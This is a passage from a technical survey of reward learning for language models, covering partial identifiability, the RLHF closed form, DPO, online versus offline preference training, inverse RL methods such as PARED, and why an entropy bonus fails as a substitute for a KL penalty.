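Analysts can try to correct the behaviour model, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions earlier attempts to do so by adding details by hand or learning the model from data. But learning the model together with the reward creates a new ambiguity, because a person who pursues r well acts just like a person who wants −r and always does the opposite of what she should. The analyst needs outside knowledge to tell them apart, such as what the person's goal is in some of the tasks.

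### Choosing a reward for a purpose

If several rewards still fit the data, most methods pick one by a convention, such as the largest margin, or use whichever one the solver returns. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, argue that the choice should depend on what the reward is for. They measure the error of using a reward r in place of the true reward for a given purpose. Since the true reward could be any of those that fit, they choose the r that minimizes the largest error over all of them.

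In their example, an analyst sees a driver going 100 km/h in a 50 km/h zone when she is late, and wants to predict her speed when she isn't. Under one feasible reward she always drives fast, and under the other she breaks the limit only when she is late. Choosing either one risks an error of 50 km/h. A reward that predicts 75 km/h is never wrong by more than 25 km/h, even though it is certainly not her true reward.

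That reward would be a poor choice for other purposes, such as predicting whether she will break the limit, because 75 km/h implies that she always does. Lazzati and Metelli conclude that different uses of the same data generally need different rewards. Their rule gives an unlikely reward as much influence as a likely one. It also assumes that the true reward is in the feasible set, which may be false if the behaviour model is wrong.

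### Checks to run before using a reward

- **Refit from several starting rewards.** For each pair of answers, compute dist_P with the new environment's transition probabilities. If the distance is large, the data don't settle how an agent should behave there.
- **Compute the eigenvalues of the Hessian.** A value near zero marks a combination of weights that the data barely determine. For the traveller with three routes, the eigenvalues are 0.41 and 0.04. The smaller one belongs to raising both weights together, so her trips determine the difference between the weights about three times as precisely as their overall level.
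- **Compute θ₂ before collecting more demonstrations.** If the angle between two candidate environments is only a few degrees, look for a more different pair.
- **Change the assumptions and refit.** Try other values of γ and τ and another regulariser, and rely only on conclusions that survive.
- **Train a new agent from scratch in a changed environment.** Compare it with a few demonstrations recorded there and with a policy cloned from the original data. If the clone does better, the reward isn't ready to use.

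## Using the reward to train language models

Developers of the most capable language models usually fit a reward to people's comparisons and then train the model on that reward. This training also maximises the regularised return, but with a different penalty. Because the solution has a closed form, developers can skip fitting a separate reward. Most of the mathematics stays convex for a table of responses but not for a neural network.

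### Text generation as a decision process

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt x plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the state. The probability π(y|x) of a response y is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Most methods give one reward r(x,y) to the finished response and don't discount.

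The transitions are known and deterministic, so the terms for luck that made the likelihood non-convex in maximum-entropy IRL are zero. The states also form a tree, with only one path to each state. For a single prompt, a policy over complete responses is therefore a list of probabilities that sum to one, like the traveller's choice among routes.

The list is far too long to write down. Zeng and colleagues report that Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 10^270 sequences of 53 tokens, about the length of a short summary.

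### The RLHF objective and its solution

The standard procedure starts with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce demonstrated responses. The result serves as the reference policy π_ref. After fitting a reward to comparisons, the developer solves

maximise Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) − β KL(π, π_ref),

averaged over prompts, where KL(π, π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). The penalty keeps the model close to responses like those that people compared, where the reward is more reliable.

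To find the solution for one prompt, define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Substituting this for r in the objective leaves

β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*).

The policy appears only in the KL divergence, which is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise. So π* is the unique best policy, and its regularised return is β log Z(x).

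This is the regularised return from earlier with a different reference point. The penalty is the sum of two terms: β Σ π log π, which is negative entropy with strength τ = β, and −β Σ π log π_ref, which is linear in π. Moving the linear term into the reward gives entropy-regularised reinforcement learning with the reward r + β log π_ref. If π_ref is uniform, the extra term is a constant and π* is the ordinary softmax.

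For example, suppose a model can give three replies to a prompt, with reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the rewards are the traveller's 1.79, 1.10 and 0. With β = 1, the exponentials are 6, 3 and 1, so the weights are 1.2, 0.9 and 0.5. Dividing by their sum, 2.6, gives probabilities of about 0.46, 0.35 and 0.19.

| β | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Average reward | KL from reference |
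|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 1.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 1.53 | 0.71 |

With β = 2, the second reply is the most likely, although the first has the highest reward. A smaller β makes the policy depend more on the reward.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for real prompts, so developers approximate π* by sampling. In *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a common choice, the model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely while limiting how far the policy moves.

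### From the closed form to direct preference optimisation

In 2023 Rafailov and co-authors introduced *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which uses the closed form in reverse. Any policy π that gives positive probability to the same responses as π_ref is the best policy for the reward

r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

A comparison depends only on the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels. If people preferred y_w to y_l, the logistic loss for that comparison becomes

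−log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

The developer minimises the sum of these losses over the policy itself. Training needs no separate reward network and no new responses from the model, which saves memory and makes DPO simpler to run.

The three replies show the cancellation. The log-ratios of their probabilities (0.46, 0.35, 0.19) to the reference probabilities are 0.84, 0.14 and −0.96. Subtracting the third log-ratio from all three gives the original rewards, 1.79, 1.10 and 0, up to rounding. If an evaluator prefers replies with the Bradley–Terry probabilities for these rewards, DPO therefore reaches the same policy as fitting the rewards and then optimising them.

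Incomplete comparisons do not determine a unique policy. If the evaluator compares only replies 1 and 2 and prefers reply 1 two-thirds of the time, any policy with π(1)/π(2) = 4/3 minimizes the loss, so the policies (0.46, 0.35, 0.19) and (0.04, 0.03, 0.93) fit equally well. Fitting a table of rewards has the same problem.

DPO and RLHF differ when the reference policy never gives some reply. In an example that Zeng and colleagues reproduce, the reference probabilities for three replies are (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the only comparison favours reply 1 over reply 2. Every policy of the form (α, 0, 1−α) with α > 0 brings the DPO loss to zero, including policies that almost always give reply 3. RLHF cannot produce such a policy, because giving reply 3 any probability makes the KL penalty infinite.

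### Where the convexity survives

Suppose each complete response y has its own number u(y), called a *logit*, and π(y|x) = exp(u(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(u(y′)). The normalisers cancel in log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), which leaves u(y_w) − u(y_l). The DPO loss is therefore the logistic loss, −log σ(z), where z is a linear function of the logits plus a constant, so it is convex in the logits.

The DPO loss is also convex in θ for *log-linear* policies, in which u(y) = θ·φ(x,y) for known features φ. DPO is then a logistic regression on the differences in features, with a fixed offset for each pair set by the reference policy. But the loss is not convex in the probabilities themselves. With β = 1, it contains the term log(1 + c π(y_l|x)/π(y_w|x)) for some c > 0, which is concave in π(y_l|x) when π(y_w|x) is fixed.

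Language models assign logits to single tokens, so the normalisers of two responses cancel only in the states the responses share. After the responses diverge, each has its own normalisers, and the DPO loss contains some of them with a plus sign and others with a minus sign.

The loss is not convex, even in a complete table of next-token logits. Suppose a rejected reply has two tokens, and the second has probability σ(v) after the first. If β = 1 and everything else is held fixed so that the other terms sum to zero, the loss is log(1 + σ(v)). This is 0.41 at v = 0, 0.63 at v = 2 and 0.68 at v = 4, so the value at the midpoint is above the average of the ends, 0.54, which is impossible for a convex function.

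| Problem | Unknowns | Convex? |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a reward to comparisons | A reward for each response, or feature weights | Yes |
| Finding the best policy for a known reward | Probabilities of whole responses | Yes |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Logits of whole responses or of single tokens | Yes |
| DPO | Logits of whole responses, or feature weights | Yes |
| DPO | Logits of single tokens | No |
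| Any of these | All the parameters of a neural network | Generally no |

Supervised fine-tuning stays convex in token logits because every normaliser enters its loss with the same sign. Reward fitting is also convex if the developer freezes a network and trains only a final linear layer, using the network's output as fixed features. Developers normally train the whole network, which gives better features but loses the guarantee of convexity.

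### When RLHF and direct likelihood agree

It isn't obvious why anyone should fit a reward model before training the policy. The reward model gets all its information about people's preferences from the comparisons and the starting model, and the responses that the policy generates add none. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this observation in theorems.

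They compare the class of policies that the developer can train with the class of rewards that the developer can fit. The classes match if the rewards are exactly the functions log π(y|x) for policies π in the policy class. If the classes match and every optimisation succeeds, fitting a reward and then maximising reward plus entropy gives the same policy as maximising the likelihood of the comparisons directly.

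The proof has two steps. First, both fits minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so the best reward is log π̂, where π̂ is the best policy under direct likelihood. Second, the policy that maximises this reward plus entropy is proportional to exp(log π̂), which is π̂. The result holds for any number of comparisons, however badly they cover the possible responses.

The theorem states that RLHF and DPO agree when there is a reference policy. It also assumes that the policy class contains the policies that would minimise the direct likelihood loss and the DPO loss over all possible policies.

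### The summarisation experiments

Practice doesn't match the theorem. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 93,000 human comparisons. They compared ordinary "offline" DPO with an "online" version that has four steps:

1. Fit a reward model to the same comparisons.
2. Generate 25 summaries of each post with the current policy.
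3. Rank them with the reward model and keep the best and the worst as a new pair.
4. Run DPO on the new pairs.

Both versions started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same loss, settings and number of gradient steps. The reward model had the same architecture as the policy, apart from one linear layer that outputs the score. GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries of 600 posts with human-written ones. The researchers repeated the training with three random seeds.

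Online training had the higher win rate, by 10 to 12 percentage points, and this gap stayed about the same when the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the comparisons. With 600 posts, each win rate has a sampling error of about two points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. An online round that started from the offline DPO model also beat a second pass of offline DPO over the original data.

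GPT-4o's preferences don't explain the gap either, because the online round also improved the regularised likelihood of the human comparisons, which doesn't depend on GPT-4o. The offline method was meant to maximise this likelihood but had missed a better solution.

Zeng and colleagues report a similar result for chatbot responses. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, a model trained with PPO beat one trained with DPO 42% of the time, lost 30% of the time and tied in the rest. The two models differed in optimisation method as well as data, so this is weaker evidence about why online training helps.

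### Why online training won

Swamy and colleagues propose that a reward is often simpler than the policy that maximises it. Recognising a good summary, for example, may be simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complex ones, so the reward model can be accurate when a directly trained policy is not. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, instead of every policy the network can represent.

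Swamy (2026), in *Efficient Interactive Learning*, illustrates the difference with a maze. The reward function only has to encode where the goal is, but the optimal action values have to encode the way there from every square. A language model's token logits are such action values, up to a shift in each state. For β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, they equal

q(s,a) = log Σ exp(r(x,y)), summed over all responses y that continue from s with token a.

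These values contain no information that isn't in r, but they are harder to represent, so fitting them directly takes more comparisons. Online training computes them from r instead, which needs fewer comparisons but more computation. This explanation requires networks that learn simple functions more easily, so it can't apply to tables, which have one entry per state and action for both rewards and policies.

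The researchers tested several rival explanations.

Easier optimisation probably doesn't explain the advantage of online training over offline training. Both used the same loss and number of steps. If extra samples made the search easier, adding more should have helped further, but nearly tripling the number of posts barely changed the win rate.

*Reward models can learn from more varied data.* The researchers replaced the human comparisons with narrower data: pairs of summaries from the starting model, labelled by GPT-4o. Adding an online round after offline DPO still helped.

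Reward models do generalise better to unfamiliar responses, and the results support this. But they also predict held-out comparisons from the original data better, which their advantage on unfamiliar responses doesn't explain. Zeng and colleagues likewise found that, on RewardBench, the reward implied by a DPO policy scored the better response higher only 51.2% of the time, 20 points below the reward they fitted separately to comparisons.

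*Online algorithms make use of the size of reward differences.* Swamy rules this out because DPO receives only the order of two responses.

*Offline DPO fails to stay close to the reference policy.* The KL penalty averages over the policy's own responses, but an offline method sees only the responses in its dataset. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap between online and offline DPO, but reply that both used the same loss. This reply is incomplete, because the online data came from the policy, so the same loss could control the policy on the responses it produces. When the comparisons used summaries from the starting model, a single online round from that model only matched offline DPO, as we would expect if the gap depends on how well the data cover the policy's responses.

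Under the simplicity hypothesis, online training should have no advantage when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers tested this with two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, and the advantage shrank to about one percentage point. It disappeared when they labelled and scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a hidden human summary. Judging by ROUGE-L is no easier than writing, because a judge has to know the hidden summary and could copy it.

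Short summaries are also easier for a data set to cover, so the two-word test doesn't separate the simplicity and coverage explanations. The ROUGE-L test is more informative. The ROUGE-L pairs and the pairs that GPT-4o labelled both came from the starting model, yet an extra online round helped with GPT-4o's labels and not with ROUGE-L's. Coverage alone doesn't predict this difference. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the researchers chose the ROUGE-L pairs from 25 summaries per post and the other pairs from two.

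In another test, reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as those as large as the policy, and even larger ones did no better. This fits the idea that judging summaries is simple, which is plausibly part of the explanation, but all these experiments used one task and fairly small models. If the hypothesis is right, the gap should also vanish with enough comparisons, but the experiments didn't reach that point.

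### Rewards from demonstrations alone

Supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning, since it maximises the average of log π(y|x) over demonstrated responses. Zeng and colleagues describe IRL for language models as the same problem with one added condition, that π must be the best policy for some reward in a chosen class. Under the closed form,

β log π*(y|x) = r(x,y) − β log Z(x) + β log π_ref(y|x).

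The last term doesn't depend on r, so the analyst maximises the average of r(x,y) − β log Z(x). Since β log Z(x) is the best regularised return, this average is the negative of the suboptimality loss, up to a constant. It is concave in r when r is a table of rewards.

As with the closed-form rewards earlier, IRL and supervised fine-tuning give the same policy if the reward can be any function of the response. IRL can improve on fine-tuning only if the reward class is restricted, or if training a network on a reward finds a better policy than training it to copy the demonstrations.

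Swamy and colleagues prove a related result about *self-play fine-tuning* (SPIN), which treats each demonstration as preferred to a response the model generated. With a linear loss, the average update equals that of supervised fine-tuning. The model's own responses contribute nothing on average, because the probabilities of all responses always sum to one.

A common argument for IRL is that a cloned policy makes small errors, reaches unfamiliar states and then makes larger errors. Zeng and colleagues cite a bound on the resulting performance loss that grows with the square of the task's length. But they also cite a recent result that exactly minimising the fine-tuning loss gives guarantees that don't deteriorate on long tasks. Exact minimisation isn't possible for a neural network, and they know of no study of how the remaining optimisation error affects performance.

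They tested IRL on a seven-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on the UltraChat conversations, using the alternating method from their joint fit but without the comparisons. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups scored out of 10, the model improved from 5.37 to 6.33 after one round and 6.60 after two. SPIN reached 6.16 after one round but fell to 3.29 after two. The model could therefore still learn from the demonstrations after ordinary fine-tuning, even though another language model had written them.

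### A small reward that people can inspect

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) restricts the reward much more. Its method, PARED, describes each response by eight numbers: another language model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the proportions of several topics, and the length. A logistic classifier uses these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's responses. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that a response is a demonstration.

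When the policy's responses are fixed, fitting the classifier is a convex problem with 44 weights and an intercept, and anyone can read from the weights how each feature affects the score. As in adversarial imitation, training alternates between refitting the classifier on recent responses and improving the policy with a KL penalty. The full problem, which includes training a neural policy, is not convex.

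In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with about three billion parameters, and fitted a separate reward for each audience. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the responses after training with the original model's responses to 400 new prompts per audience. The table gives the win rates, excluding ties.

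| Further training | Starting from the original model | Starting after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.0% |
| DPO, with demonstrations as preferred responses | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Average of helpfulness and harmlessness scores as reward | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

When applied to the original model, PARED did no better than maximising the average of the two scores, so most of the improvement there may come from the model that supplied the scores rather than from the demonstrations. After fine-tuning, PARED improved the model, whereas maximising the scores made it worse. In that case, it helped to learn how helpful, harmless and long the demonstrations were, instead of assuming that higher scores are always better. PARED's lead over DPO is less certain because their 95% confidence intervals overlap.

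With only 500 demonstrations, fine-tuning alone won 57.9% of comparisons, while PARED won 64.6% without fine-tuning and 65.5% after it. The small reward class probably helps when data are scarce.

The classifier was much better at recognising demonstrations than at choosing among a model's responses. Given a random demonstration and a random response from a different model, GPT-OSS-20B, it scored the demonstration higher 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when it picked the best of 16 responses from that model, its choice beat a random one only 58.2% of the time. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 responses were too similar for the choice to matter much.

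PARED can't detect any quality that its eight features omit, and the paper warns that a small reward doesn't prevent a policy from exploiting it. Language models wrote the demonstrations, scored the features and judged the results, so the experiments don't show how well the method learns from people.

Other recent methods define the reward differently. According to Wiliński and colleagues, RARO (2025) trains a policy together with a critic that compares its answers with an expert's. VARL (2026) combines a classifier of demonstrations with rewards for answers that a program can check, so that the policy can't score well just by exploiting the checker. EBFT (2026) matches average features from a frozen language model, which extends Abbeel and Ng's idea to features that nobody chose by hand.

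### Replacing the reference policy with entropy

The KL penalty is negative entropy plus a term for the reference policy, so a developer might drop the reference term to avoid running a second model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) examines the effects of dropping it.

They begin with *simple preference optimisation* (SimPO), an offline method from 2024 that works well without a reference policy. With an entropy bonus of strength α, the closed form is r(x,y) = α log π(y|x) + α log Z(x). Substituting this into the comparison loss gives

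−log σ( α log π(y_w|x) − α log π(y_l|x) ).

SimPO uses this loss with two changes that don't follow from the derivation. It divides each log-probability by the response's length, and it requires the preferred response to lead by a fixed margin.

Çağatan and Akgün then trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters online, on the summarisation task that Swamy and colleagues used. They fitted a reward model and compared an entropy bonus with a KL penalty in reinforcement learning. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where the KL penalty worked well, every model with an entropy bonus soon *over-optimised*, meaning it exploited errors in the reward model while its summaries got worse.

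Lower learning rates helped only some models. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest model trained stably and improved, but it did equally well with no entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not improve on its starting point with any of the entropy bonuses tested, even at 5 × 10⁻⁸. The largest model was stable at 10⁻⁷. Entropy tended to rise in the runs that failed and fall in the stable ones.

An entropy bonus is a poor substitute for the KL penalty because it lacks the term β log π_ref. Suppose the model with three replies could also give a nonsensical fourth reply, which the reference policy gives one time in 10,000 and the reward model mistakenly scores at 3. With β = 1, the probability of this reply is about 0.08% under RLHF but 67% with an entropy bonus of the same strength. The KL penalty also fails if the mistaken score is high enough, since a score of 12 would raise the probability under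 RLHF to 86%.

Çağatan and Akgün write that an entropy bonus lacks the restoring force of a KL penalty. The KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference, which pulls the policy back. The entropy bonus instead rewards the policy for making any response less likely, sensible or not.

They also reversed the sign of the bonus, so that it penalised entropy. This prevented over-optimisation in the smallest model at 10⁻⁶ but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, where much tighter limits on each policy update also failed to prevent it. These tests suggest that the entropy bonus contributes to the failures but isn't their only cause. Each configuration ran with a single random seed, so the differences between model sizes could partly be chance.

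SimPO may avoid these failures because it trains only on recorded responses and never rewards the model for finding new ones. Its fixed margin may also partly replace the reference policy. In DPO, the reference policy enters each comparison only through log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ), which acts as a margin that varies from pair to pair. When Çağatan and Akgün measured this quantity during DPO training of the smallest model, its batch averages stayed within a narrow range, which is consistent with a fixed margin having a similar effect. A fixed margin cannot replace the reference policy in online training, because the policy can move to responses that nobody has compared.
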